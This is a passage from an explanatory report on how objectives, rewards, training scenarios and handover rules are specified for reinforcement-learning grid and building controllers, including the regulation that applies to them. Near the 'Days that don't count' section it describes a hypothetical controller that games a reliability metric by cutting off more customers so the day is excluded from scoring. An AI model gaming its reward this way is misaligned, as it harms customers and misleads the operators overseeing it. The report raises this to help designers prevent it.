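CVaR can't make up for missing data either. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary mean after a worst-case change in the probabilities, which can multiply each outcome's probability only up to a fixed limit. For CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes, that limit is 100, so the storm's probability rises from 0.1% to 10% and the mean is again $0.1\times500+0.9\times1=50.9$. If the storm never appears in the data, its probability there is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 100.

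Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* that raising the penalty for lost supply doesn't have the same effect, because it doesn't capture the risk of extreme losses or the extra harm when cuts continue for hours. Under a penalty per megawatt-hour, however high, losing 100 megawatt-hours in one night incurs the same total penalty as losing one megawatt-hour on each of 100 nights.

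Khojaste and colleagues used exact optimisation, without learning, to plan the output of gas power stations that back up offshore wind. From 15 years of demand data, they sorted net demand (demand minus wind power) into four levels. Each level covers about a quarter of the hours, so the worst hour in 15 years shares a level with thousands of milder ones. Risk-averse planning can respond only to extremes that the model distinguishes. The researchers say that a model based entirely on historical data suits long-term planning better than live operation.

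Learned controllers can also use CVaR. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to several microgrids, small local grids with their own power sources. During training, a shared network evaluates the controllers' decisions by the CVaR of load-shedding losses across combinations of solar output and demand. The loss adds up the cuts in all the microgrids at a single price, so a plan that makes every cut in one neighbourhood gets the same risk score as one that shares the cuts equally.

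The method also makes training harder. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that such objectives usually break the linear structure that standard constrained learning relies on, so they need special algorithms. They use data less efficiently too, because the learning signal from a batch of 1,000 simulated days comes mainly from the ten worst.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to make better use of scarce data through extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how likely very large losses are from the pattern of moderately large ones. A controller trained this way could give some weight to a storm worse than any on record. But the method assumes the pattern continues. If moderate storms only bring down lines, while a severe one also floods substations, extrapolating from the moderate storms could badly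 underestimate the loss.

### Worst cases and opponents

Worst-case training, also called robust training, ignores probabilities. The designer lists a set $\Omega$ of possible conditions, and training looks for the policy whose cost is lowest in the worst of them:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\omega\in\Omega}\ C(\pi,\omega)$$

This criterion chooses B over A even if no storm has ever occurred, as long as the set includes one. It can also favor absurdly cautious policies. A third policy that cost 40 on every ordinary day and 49 in the storm would beat B, even though its average cost would be about 24 times B's. The designer therefore has to leave out conditions that are too unlikely or too expensive to prepare for, which informally reintroduces probability.

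Grid operators already use a version of this idea in the N-1 standard. De Jong and colleagues had earlier compared two search programs. A greedy program picks the action that gives the lowest maximum line loading on the grid as it stands. An N-1 program picks the action that keeps the maximum loading lowest if any one line fails. The N-1 program ran a simulated grid better than the greedy one, both with and without outages. Neither program involved learning, but the result is good evidence that planning for possible failures can help. The N-1 program needs more computing, because on a grid with 20 lines it has to check about 20 possible failures for every action.

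Training against an opponent is a less demanding way to include failures. In the strict form, the opponent also learns, searching for the attacks that hurt the policy most. Grid simulations often use a milder opponent. The one in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) disconnects a random line from a preset list, waits before attacking again, and always lets the line return to service. De Jong and colleagues use one that disconnects a line twice a day, for four hours each time.

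These attacks are random, so training still maximises an average, and a rare combination of failures has little effect on that average. Also, a line that is not on the preset list never fails this way in training.

Opponents are also poor substitutes for storms. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, the opponent on the 118-substation grid can disconnect three lines at once, but only one in each of three areas. A real storm often brings down several lines close together, which this rule excludes. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues describe opponent attacks as unforeseen events such as bad weather, but the simulator's demand and generation data represent ideal conditions. A controller may therefore be trained on line losses without the surge in heating demand or the loss of wind power that the same storm could cause.

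### What happened when an opponent attacked

Van der Sar and colleagues measured the effect of an opponent on the 14-substation grid. They trained five PPO controllers without an opponent and five with one, then tested all ten in both conditions. For comparison, they tested a program that does nothing and a greedy program, which simulates each available action and picks the best for the next five minutes. The table shows how much of a 28-day period, on average, each kept the grid running.

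| Controller | No opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.90% | 1.92% |
| PPO, trained without an opponent | 87.31% | 4.69% |
| PPO, trained with an opponent | 57.89% | 5.74% |
| Greedy simulation | 100% | 9.03% |

Under attack, the ordinary PPO controllers lost the grid after about 32 hours. Controllers trained with the opponent lasted seven hours longer, but without attacks they lost the grid about eight days sooner than the ordinary ones.

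The greedy program has no trained policy, yet its survival fell from the full 28 days to about two and a half, so the fall can't be blamed on learning or on the reward alone. Part of the reason may be that the test is close to impossible. Van der Sar and colleagues cite earlier work that found the grid almost inoperable when certain lines were out, and recommend repeating the test with a more balanced opponent.

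The objective could still be part of the problem. The greedy program considers only the next step and assumes that no further line will fail, so it doesn't prepare for attacks, and the PPO controllers' reward doesn't call for preparation either. Running the N-1 program against the same attacks would help separate the two explanations. If it also failed within days, the cause would probably be the grid or the opponent rather than the objective.

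The PPO controllers trained with the opponent also used different learning settings from the other group, including more passes over each batch of data, so the opponent may not account for all of their poorer results in calm conditions. Their training curves suggest that they didn't learn effectively, and training five times as long barely helped. Even after combining the best choices from all their experiments, van der Sar and colleagues reached only 8.65% under attack, below the greedy program's result.

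Restricting the controllers to nine of the 178 switching actions gave the best survival under attack, but the worst without attacks, of the action sets tested. A designer who tested only without attacks would have rejected the restriction.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues are more optimistic about training with an opponent. Their controllers earned less reward when trained this way, but the results varied less between runs. The team interprets this lower variation during training as a sign of more stable and robust policies, but it is weak evidence, because controllers that all fail early also give similar results. Demonstrating robustness requires measuring survival under conditions that were absent from training.

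### Layouts the controller has never seen

De Jong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on neural networks trained to copy the choices of the greedy and N-1 programs, which is imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They trained the networks on data from the complete 14-substation grid and from six versions each missing one line, then tested them on two versions each missing a line that had not been removed in training.

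De Jong and colleagues compared a fully connected network with two graph networks. The fully connected network receives all the measurements as one list in a fixed order. The graph networks treat each generator, load and line end as a point and pass information along the connections between them, so removing a line changes the graph. One graph network represents only current connections, while the other also represents the connections a switch could make.

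On familiar layouts, the graph network with possible connections did best, followed by the fully connected network and then the graph network with only current connections. On unfamiliar layouts, both graph networks generalised better than the fully connected one, so results under familiar conditions were a poor guide to how well a design would generalise. Two missing lines on one small grid are a narrow test, but they showed that the network's design affects robustness even when the target behaviour is the same.

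*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) supports this with reinforcement-learning experiments. It varied only the graph used to represent the grid, keeping the PPO training method, available actions and training budget fixed. The choice of graph materially affected learning and robustness, and a compact graph of substations outperformed more detailed representations.

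For local distribution networks, *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) found that giving a controller more information about the network's shape raised its average performance on outages it hadn't trained on. It used three separate test samples, and the results didn't become more variable. However, new outages drawn by the same process as the training ones test only whether a controller has memorised its examples, not whether it can handle a kind of event that the process never produces.

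These experiments mostly vary which lines are out. The stress tests in *PowerZooJax* instead raised demand or lowered line limits, one at a time. A heat wave does both at once, because people use more air conditioning and hot air reduces how much current the lines can carry. A controller can pass each test separately and still fail when both conditions occur together.

### When to hand control back

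No set of scenarios covers everything, so a controller needs a rule for when to stop acting and hand over to a person or a simpler program. The activation threshold instead determines when the controller starts acting. According to van der Sar and colleagues, published controllers start acting when the most heavily loaded line reaches between 60% and 100% of its limit, with an average threshold of about 93%. The learned policy therefore gets control when the grid is under stress, which is also when a handover rule may have to take control away.

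Line loading therefore can't be the only trigger. Suppose a line's loading rises by two percentage points every five minutes, and an operator needs 20 minutes to understand the situation. The operator has to receive the alert at 92% to act before the line reaches 100%. If the policy activates only at 95%, the operator would take over before the policy had done anything.

A better trigger measures how unfamiliar the conditions are. The controller could hand over control when more lines are out than in any training scenario, when demand is outside the training range, or when measured flows differ from the simulator's predictions by more than a set amount. Another option is to train several policies separately and hand over control when they disagree.

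The policy's forecast of its performance is a poor trigger because it comes from the same training as the policy. If policy A's training had not included the storm, it might still forecast a cost of 1 on the morning of the storm. Safety filters have the same weakness if they use the same faulty model of the grid.

False alarms limit how sensitive the trigger can be. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If 1% of them set off a false alarm, operators get almost three a day, or about 2,900 over the 1,000 days that contain one storm. Requiring the warning to persist for three steps would remove many false alarms but delay real ones by ten minutes. The attention limit in the 2021 grid competition was a response to the same trade-off.

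Who or what takes over also matters. On a damaged grid, it is not safe for the controller to stop acting. In the opponent test, the grid failed after about 13 hours when no action was taken, and after about two and a half days under the greedy program. The program needed less than half a second per decision, so it could keep a small grid running while a person took over. A large grid has too many possible actions to simulate them all in time. On a grid of any size, the program chooses well only if its model of the damaged network is accurate.

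A complete rule must also set how long the policy keeps acting during the handover and what must be true before it regains control. If the same threshold triggers both the handover and the return, control may switch back and forth. One way to avoid this is to hand over when three lines are out and return control only after all of them have been back for an hour. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a similar precaution in a 2022 controller, which had to wait a minimum time between attempts to restore the grid's original layout. Operators who take over once every few years will also need regular drills.

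The problem is smaller if people keep control throughout. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has a tool called GridOptions that uses conventional simulation to suggest grid layouts for the next day. De Jong and colleagues, two of whom work at TenneT, report that even simple strategies could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. But the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for same-day use, so its developers want to add machine learning.

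### When many operators use AI

A controller's conditions include the behavior of other operators. A policy that works well while most of them make small, cautious changes may do worse once they start using software as well. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND studied a simplified version of this problem in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

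Their model is a game between generators, which choose how much power to produce, and companies that choose how much demand to serve. Each has its own costs or benefits, and all of them lose if total generation doesn't match total demand plus losses. In each round, the model selects one operator at random, and that operator may change its decision unless a communication fault has cut it off. It picks action $a$ with probability

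$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T\,u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{T\,u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff from the action and $T$ sets how strongly the operator favours the best one. Bad choices are unlikely but possible.

In this model, an operator with "AI" can consider every possible action, while one without it considers only actions close to its current one. No operator has a trained policy. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type, ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting, and measured the combined payoff of all operators.

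The combined payoff rose slowly and stayed high when there were very few AI operators. As their number increased, the payoff rose faster, but more runs then dropped to a much worse state. The paper describes six AI operators of each type as stable in one place and unstable in another, so it is unclear how many it takes for instability to begin.

The cause was the size of the occasional mistakes. If an operator without AI produces 10 megawatts too much, the next one can probably correct it. If an AI operator produces 400 megawatts too much, the next operator may not have enough room to respond, or may make another mistake. In the researchers' version of the original game, where every player could choose from the full range, runs that reached the worse state never recovered.

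Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that made decisions more often, stayed connected more reliably, or chose the best action more consistently. None of these advantages caused the same decline. When they limited AI operators to small changes but kept the other advantages, the system was stable, but its final payoff was about 60 times further below zero than with a few unrestricted AI operators. Limiting the range of actions prevented the worst outcome but made the system considerably less efficient. The researchers suggest a wider limit might do better, and recommend either human oversight or restricting AI to less critical positions.

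According to RAND's essay for general readers, operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves. The model doesn't simulate this, since its operators respond to payoffs and don't try to interpret each other. It also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and the working paper has not been through formal peer review. Its results are a reason to test several controllers together before many operators adopt them, but they don't show how many controllers a real grid could tolerate.

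## Experiments that compare specification choices

Two published grid controllers usually differ in their reward, training scenarios, hand-written rules and learning algorithm. If one keeps a simulated grid running longer, it is unclear which difference was responsible. A controlled comparison changes one part of the specification, keeps the rest fixed and trains new controllers for each version.

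Researchers train each version of the specification several times with different seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random-number generator) and compare the average results. They do this because training starts with random values in the neural network and uses scenarios in a random order, so the same specification can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next.

The versions also need a common measure that is separate from their rewards. If one controller earns 1 point per step and another earns 500 points for completing an episode, their returns are on different scales and don't show which ran the grid better.

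Van der Sar and colleagues made a series of such comparisons on the 14-substation grid. Their baseline was a PPO controller with the margin reward, 133 switching actions and an activation threshold of 95%. For each variation, they trained controllers with five seeds, normally for 100,000 decisions each, and measured the share of 28-day episodes the controllers completed in scenarios not used for training.

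### Six rewards with similar results

The table shows the results for six rewards. The last column comes from a repeat with different learning settings, which made more passes over each batch of data and encouraged the policy to vary its actions.

| Reward | Episodes completed | With other learning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 78.6% | 70.8% |
| Margins, plus a completion bonus and a larger collapse penalty | 81.0% | 69.9% |
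| Constant | 78.4% | 71.0% |
| Maximum loading | 74.8% | 71.4% |
| Energy losses | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Exponential | 75.6% | 71.8% |

The returns differed greatly between these rewards, but the completion rates didn't. The reward with the bonus ranked first under the original learning settings and last under the other settings, so the ranking is not a good guide for choosing a reward.

Even the gap of 9.4 percentage points in the first column could be noise, because the published averages don't show how much results varied between seeds. If completion rates had a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, the averages for six equally good rewards would typically differ by about 11 points from best to worst.

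It may seem odd that a constant reward does as well as one that measures line loading. But the controller stops earning points when the grid collapses. If every step earns 1 and collapse is $k$ steps away, the return is

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the return is about 10 points if collapse is 10 steps away, 63 if it is 100 steps away and 99 if it is 500 steps away, so the controller gains by postponing collapse. If the simulator kept giving 1 point per step after a blackout, every policy would have the same return and the controller would have nothing to learn from. The incentive to postpone collapse therefore comes from the rule that ends the episode at a blackout, which the other five rewards also use.

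The activation threshold may have helped too. The policy makes decisions only when a line is heavily loaded, so there are relatively few decisions between a bad one and the collapse it causes. The constant reward might do worse on a larger grid or without a threshold.

The choice of reward made more difference among controllers trained with an opponent and tested without one. For five of the six rewards, completion ranged from 26.2% with the maximum-loading reward to 58.2% with the exponential one. The constant reward came second, at 48.0%, well ahead of the margin reward at 35.4%. This ranking doesn't fit one possible explanation for the larger differences: an opponent can cause collapses that no action would have prevented, so the end of an episode may be a poorer guide to which actions were good, which would make the reward at each step more important.

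The experiment provides little evidence about rewards with different aims, because all six encourage the controller to keep the whole grid running. A controller trained on a reward that favored early collapse, like those in the earlier examples, would probably have completed very few episodes, which would have made the choice of reward look decisive.

None of the six rewards distinguishes between customers, and van der Sar and colleagues recorded no outcomes by customer group. Because an episode ended at the first disconnection, the simulation could at most have shown who lost power first. The experiment therefore does not show that rewards matter little for fairness. Vassallo and colleagues did change the aim, by adding a fairness term, and their results changed a great deal.

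### Thresholds, actions and observations

Other choices changed the completion rate much more. In the next table, each threshold applies both in training and in use.

| Choice | Versions tested | Episodes completed | With other learning settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% | 13.0–92.6% | 0.0–86.2% |
| Available actions | 9, 73, 133, 178 | 27.0–78.6% | 19.0–89.0% |
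| Observations | six sets | 72.0–92.8% | 65.2–72.8% |

Under both learning settings, completion rose with each increase in the threshold. With the original settings, controllers that waited until a line reached 99% of its limit also spent less time with overloaded lines than those that acted from 80% (0.009% of steps, compared with 0.149%). They used about 14 different switching actions on average, compared with 77. This supports the explanation for RL2Grid's idle rule, that much of the switching on a healthy grid is unnecessary or harmful.

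The threshold used during operation affected completion rates more than the threshold used during training. Controllers trained at 80% completed 60.6% of episodes when operated at 99%, but controllers trained at 99% completed only 2.4% when operated at 80%. An operator can therefore improve some controllers without retraining them. Raising the threshold on the already trained baseline controllers from 95% to 99% increased their completion rate from 78.6% to 91.6%.

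The comparison gave each controller the same number of decisions, but a controller with a high threshold makes fewer decisions per simulated day, so it trained on more days. Van der Sar and colleagues repeated the training with equal computing time, and the 80% controllers still performed worse. They expect results to worsen at some threshold above 100%, because lines may disconnect before the policy acts.

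Giving the policy less information sometimes helped. Controllers that observed only the loading of each line completed 92.8% of episodes, while the baseline, which also observed generation, demand and the grid's layout, completed 78.6%. Under the other learning settings, these controllers completed slightly fewer episodes than the baseline.

The results for actions also depended on the learning settings. Nine actions were too few under both groups of settings, but the controllers with 73 actions completed 53.6% of episodes under one group and 86.6% under the other. A designer who tested the 73 actions only under the first group would probably have rejected a good set of actions.

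These ranges depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. A set of nine actions is only 5% of the full set, and a threshold of 80% is well below the average for published controllers. Moving the threshold from 95% to 99% made a difference of 14 points, which is more than the whole range for rewards but much less than the 80 points in the table.

The effects of these choices also aren't additive, and a choice that makes a large difference to a mediocre controller may make little difference to a good one. When van der Sar and colleagues combined the best version of nearly every choice, the controllers completed 94.0% of episodes. They then undid one choice at a time. Returning the threshold to 95% should have lowered completion, but it rose to 96.3%. Restoring the fuller observations raised it to 97.8%, while removing the bonus and larger collapse penalty from the reward lowered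 it to 92.6%.

The combination was scored on the same scenarios used to select the best versions, so its result probably overstates its performance somewhat. It still did worse than the greedy program, which completed every episode.

### A search through whole designs

Changing one choice at a time can miss interactions between choices, but testing every combination is impractical, since even fifteen yes-or-no choices give 32,768 possible designs. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) uses a search algorithm to select which designs to test.

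Their controllers learn to solve optimal power flow, a problem that grid engineers traditionally give to a solver. A controller observes the state of the grid and sets the equipment in a single action. The researchers used five versions of the problem, including minimising generation costs, controlling voltage, and shedding load as cheaply as possible.

They scored every controller against a conventional solver. If $N_{\text{RL}}$ and $N_{\text{solver}}$ are the numbers of cases in which each finds a solution within all the limits, the first measure is

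$$\text{invalid share}=1-\frac{N_{\text{RL}}}{N_{\text{solver}}}$$

The second measure is how much worse the learned solution's objective value is than the solver's, averaged over the cases where the learned solution is valid. Neither measure uses the reward, so controllers with different rewards can be compared.

Earlier work on this problem mostly used one of two rewards. With $J$ as the cost and $P$ as the penalty for breaching limits, they are

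$$R_{\text{sum}}=-J-P,\qquad R_{\text{replace}}=\begin{cases}-J+r&\text{if all limits hold}\\-P&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is a bonus large enough to make any valid solution score higher than any invalid one. Suppose one plan costs 10 and respects every limit, while another costs 4 and has a penalty of 3. The sum gives them −10 and −7, so the controller prefers the breach. With $r=20$, the second formula gives them 10 and −3, so it prefers the valid plan.

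Wolgast and Nieße wrote a formula that can produce either reward or anything between the two. Four settings control the weight on the penalty, the weight on the cost when a limit is breached, the bonus for a valid solution and the fixed deduction for an invalid one. A fifth controls whether the formula subtracts the cost of the grid's state before the controller acted. The other ten choices cover the training data, observations, episode length and the way the controller expresses its actions. Wolgast and Nieße fixed the episode length at one action after longer episodes did much worse in early tests.

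The search used NSGA-III, an evolutionary algorithm that creates new designs by combining and altering successful ones. It tried 100 designs on each problem and trained each with three seeds, for a total of 1,500 training runs. The researchers then looked for settings that were more common among the best designs than among the rest. They defined "best" in four ways, including fewest invalid solutions and lowest error.

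For each definition, only two to five of the 15 choices had a statistically significant effect across the five problems. Subtracting the starting cost helped under almost every definition, as did scaling actions to what the equipment can do at that moment, which prevents a controller from ordering a solar farm to produce power at night. A higher penalty weight reduced breaches but increased the cost.

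Some of the weaker effects may be due to chance. At the study's 5% significance level, tests of 15 choices with no effect would produce at least one false positive about half the time. The search also derived later designs from earlier ones, so the 100 designs were not independent samples.

The most useful result for enforcing safety limits came from the load-shedding problem. A handmade design based on the researchers' earlier work satisfied the limits poorly at all five penalty weights they tried, from 0.1 to 0.9. Some automated designs did far better, and the best found valid solutions in about 7% more cases than the conventional solver.

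Wolgast and Nieße attribute this to the training data. The hand-made design used only realistic grid states, whereas the better designs included many random ones. Random states probably push lines to their limits more often than realistic ones do, giving the controller more practice at avoiding breaches. The designs differed in other ways too, so a test that changed only the data would be stronger evidence. Raising the penalty didn't solve the problem in this case, although it is what an engineer who saw these breaches would naturally do.

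The researchers also tested two of the automated designs with longer training, ten seeds and data not used in the search. With DDPG, the learning algorithm used in the search, both designs beat the hand-made one on both measures. With soft actor-critic, the automated design for minimising generation costs respected the limits almost perfectly but had the largest cost error of the four combinations tested. Changing the learning algorithm had changed the compromise between cost and safety that the same specification produced. An operator who replaces the algorithm therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if every weight stays the same.

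### Heating systems and vehicle charging

A similar subtraction helped in heating and cooling. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) describes four simulated case studies in which the weather and the building's demand accounted for most of the hourly cost. If heating costs £100 in a cold hour and £60 in a mild one, a good action that saves £1 is hard to detect in a reward that changes by £40 with the weather.

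In three of the case studies, the reward subtracted what a reference controller would have spent in the same hour, so the good action earns £1 in either weather. Subtracting the reference cost doesn't change which policy is best, because the controller can't influence that cost. But in one case the controller learned successfully only with the subtraction. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore lead to very different controllers, even though the grid survey found little difference between rewards with the same general aim.

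Comparing rewards across buildings is harder because a large office uses more energy than a small one. *Building2Building* (2026), a set of test problems for building control, divides the energy and comfort terms by constants that depend on the building type and a baseline policy's performance. The same energy weight can then represent a similar trade-off in different buildings. The comfort term averages the squared temperature error over all zones, so one room 3°C too cold among nine comfortable ones scores about the same as ten rooms each 0.95°C too cold. Reporting the worst room's error as well would distinguish these cases.

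Results can also depend on the reward function or climate. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that Biemann and colleagues checked their findings under different reward functions and weather. Such checks guard against recommending a learning method that happens to suit one set of reward weights.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) compared three versions of a reward. The simplest counted only waiting time, the second added a penalty for rejections, and the third included all the paper's reward terms. The researchers trained a deep Q-network with seven seeds and compared four measures in six scenarios. The extra terms brought no clear benefit. The only nominally significant difference was a fall in energy delivered, from 820.5 to 785.8 kilowatt-hours, in one morning scenario.

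Even that fall may be due to chance, because each pair of rewards was compared on four measures in six scenarios. With 24 comparisons, about one would look significant at the 5% level if the rewards were equally good. The researchers didn't adjust for this and call the results exploratory. They sensibly make no performance claim for the terms that distinguish the full reward. Designers often add terms because each sounds reasonable, but this comparison gives little reason to think such terms help.

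### Measuring who gains and who loses

A comparison can show who gains and who loses only if it records outcomes separately for each group. Jiang and colleagues recorded outcomes by income group for their repair dispatcher, but they didn't test the dispatcher without its equity constraint. The solar experiments compared rewards with different fairness terms and measured inequality between households, but didn't group the households by income or need.

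*Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Markets* (2025) trains controllers for ten prosumers, households that both produce and use electricity, with fairness terms in their rewards. It reports three fairness scores and the rewards of individual prosumers. Since training already rewards fairness, high scores show that the controllers learned what the designers specified, but not whether households with greater needs were better off.

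*Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the number of trip requests the system can serve in each user group. It treats the placement of stations and vehicles as a planning problem, and studies one rule that protects the worst-served group and another that limits the gap between groups. Researchers could use the same measure to compare learned controllers, whatever rewards the controllers were trained on.

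A power-grid version of this experiment would need Grid2Op's option to continue an episode after a disconnection. Researchers could then assign each load to a group, change only the reward, and record how much electricity each group went without.

They would also have to measure inequality within each training run before averaging over seeds. Suppose five training runs each produce a controller that leaves one of two districts without power for ten hours a year and never cuts off the other. If three controllers cut off the first district and two cut off the second, the average outages are six hours and four, which looks fairly even. But an operator would install only one of the five controllers, and one district would then have all ten hours of outages.

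## Who sets the objective and who checks it

In the experiments described so far, the researchers who wrote the reward also measured the results. In practice, several organisations share this work. A legislature gives the network company broad duties, and a regulator turns some of them into numerical targets. The company works out what the targets are worth to it, and a software vendor or an in-house team writes the reward.

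An invented utility with 100,000 customers illustrates how an objective can change along the way:

| Stage | Who decides | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Law and licence | Legislature | Run an efficient and economical network, without unfair discrimination |
| Target | Regulator | No more than 140 minutes without power per customer per year |
| Business case | Utility | Avoid a penalty of $100,000 for each minute above the target |
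| Reward | Vendor | Subtract 1 point for each minute that a customer has no power |

The first row resembles real law, such as Britain's Electricity Act 1989, which requires distributors to maintain an efficient, coordinated and economical system. The last two rows match, since $100,000 divided among 100,000 customers is $1 per customer-minute. Unfair discrimination is gone by the second row because nobody attached a number to it.

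The business case can leave out more of the objective. If the regulator caps the penalty at 20 minutes above the target, the company pays no additional penalty from the 21st minute on. The vendor may also find that outages are too rare for the controller to learn from, and reward it for spare line capacity instead.

### What the reliability indices count

Regulators commonly measure reliability with two averages. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions per customer in a year. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes without power per customer:

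$$\text{SAIFI}=\frac{\sum_k N_k}{N},\qquad \text{SAIDI}=\frac{\sum_k N_k d_k}{N}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of customers who lose power in outage $k$, $d_k$ is the length of the outage in minutes, and $N$ is the total number of customers.

Suppose the invented utility has two outages. One cuts off 2,000 customers in the town centre for an hour, and the other cuts off 100 customers on a hillside for 20 hours. Each adds 1.2 minutes to SAIDI, but the hillside outage adds only a twentieth as much to SAIFI. A company judged on both indices would rather prevent the town-centre outage.

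Neither SAIFI nor SAIDI measures whether outages repeatedly affect the same customers. Ten two-hour outages for the same 100 customers give the same values on both indices as one two-hour outage for 1,000 customers.

The indices also count every customer once, whether it is a flat, a factory or a hospital. To cut demand by 5 megawatts, a controller could disconnect 2,500 homes that use 2 kilowatts each, or one large hospital. If these cuts count towards SAIDI, disconnecting the hospital adds 1/2,500 as much as disconnecting the homes for the same length of time. Objectives based on surveys of the value of lost load tend to favour cutting off homes, while those based on SAIDI favour cutting off large users. The vendor therefore has to build the usual protection for hospitals into the controller as a fixed rule.

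### Days that don't count

Many American utilities follow IEEE 1366, a reporting guide from an engineers' association, which separates ordinary days from "major-event days". A day falls into the second category if its SAIDI exceeds

$$T=e^{\alpha+2.5\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of daily SAIDI, usually over the previous five years. If a typical day has 0.2 minutes of outage per customer, so that $\alpha=-1.61$, and $\beta$ is 1.2, the threshold is about 4 minutes.

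Now suppose a storm cuts off 30,000 of the utility's customers for an average of ten hours, which adds 180 minutes to SAIDI. If the ordinary days add up to 135 minutes, the year's total is 315 with the storm and 135 without it. The utility meets its target of 140 only if the regulator excludes the storm. The guide assigns all of an outage's minutes to the day it began, so excluding that day also excludes the entire outage of a household still without power a week later.

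The exclusion is reasonable because weather varies so much from year to year that storms can hide whether a company is maintaining its network. The guide also recommends analysing major-event days separately instead of ignoring them. The US Energy Information Administration publishes the indices with and without major events. In 2020, the average American customer went about eight hours without power, and major events accounted for roughly six of them.

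Still, the exclusion removes the outages that do the most harm. Nazari and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths after Hurricane Maria in 2017, when many communities in Puerto Rico had no electricity for months.

A vendor who copied the exclusion into the reward would create a worse problem, because the controller could improve its score by cutting off more customers. Suppose today's outages have reached 3.8 minutes per customer, all of which count against the controller. If it cuts off another 500 customers for an hour, the total rises to 4.1 minutes, which makes the day a major event, so none of the outages count. The controller could learn to do this by trial and error, without the deliberate decision a manager would have to make.

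The vendor can avoid this by making the reward count every day, including those the regulator excludes. But if the utility has already removed major-event days from the training records it supplies, the controller still trains without storms.

Some regulators also collect figures on problems that averages can hide. New York excludes major storms from its reliability targets but examines results for each of a company's operating divisions. Pennsylvania requires larger utilities to report on the worst-performing 5% of their circuits. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, defines a category of worst-served customers by how often they lose power over several years.

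British customers can also claim a fixed payment if the company takes too long to reconnect them, though it has more time after storms. These payments affect the company's business case more directly than a published statistic does, because each long outage costs it money.

### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some infrastructure controllers as "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission explains that if these components fail, they could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy.

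The Act puts most duties on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and make sure the system keeps logs. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it.

The required documentation includes what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters. For a learned controller, this comes close to requiring a written account of the reward and its weights. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

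It is less clear which controllers count as safety components. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers any of these. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

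A controller that relieves overloaded lines may or may not be a safety component, depending partly on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. It would clearly be one if a vendor sold it as protection against cascading failures. If another vendor sold the same trained model as a way to reduce redispatch costs, it might still qualify because its failure could cause a blackout.

Lawyers have disagreed about how broad the high-risk category is. In March 2026, Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* listed load forecasting and real-time dispatch among the systems that might be high-risk, and said regulators were unlikely to read "safety component" narrowly. Two months later, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) took a narrower approach, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls "a narrow gateway". According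 to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft covers infrastructure systems that directly protect physical integrity and excludes those that only inform or optimise.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November. Under the draft guidelines, putting a person in the decision process doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk. Neither does a disclaimer in the terms of use if the marketing promotes a high-risk use.

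A controller that decides which homes get less heating at the evening peak would probably be outside the category if its purpose is to save energy, even though its decisions could leave a frail person in a cold home.

The Act is also better suited to preventing malfunctions than to preventing unfair burdens. If a reward favours cutting off the same district in every shortage, a controller that does so is working as designed. For most other high-risk uses in Annex III, public bodies and private companies providing public services must assess which groups a system may affect before they use it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* exempts critical infrastructure from this duty.

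The Act makes two other similar exceptions for infrastructure systems. It gives people affected by these systems' decisions no right to an explanation, and it has providers register the systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. Security may justify the registration rule, but it is a weaker reason for not assessing which groups a controller affects.

### Later dates and older systems

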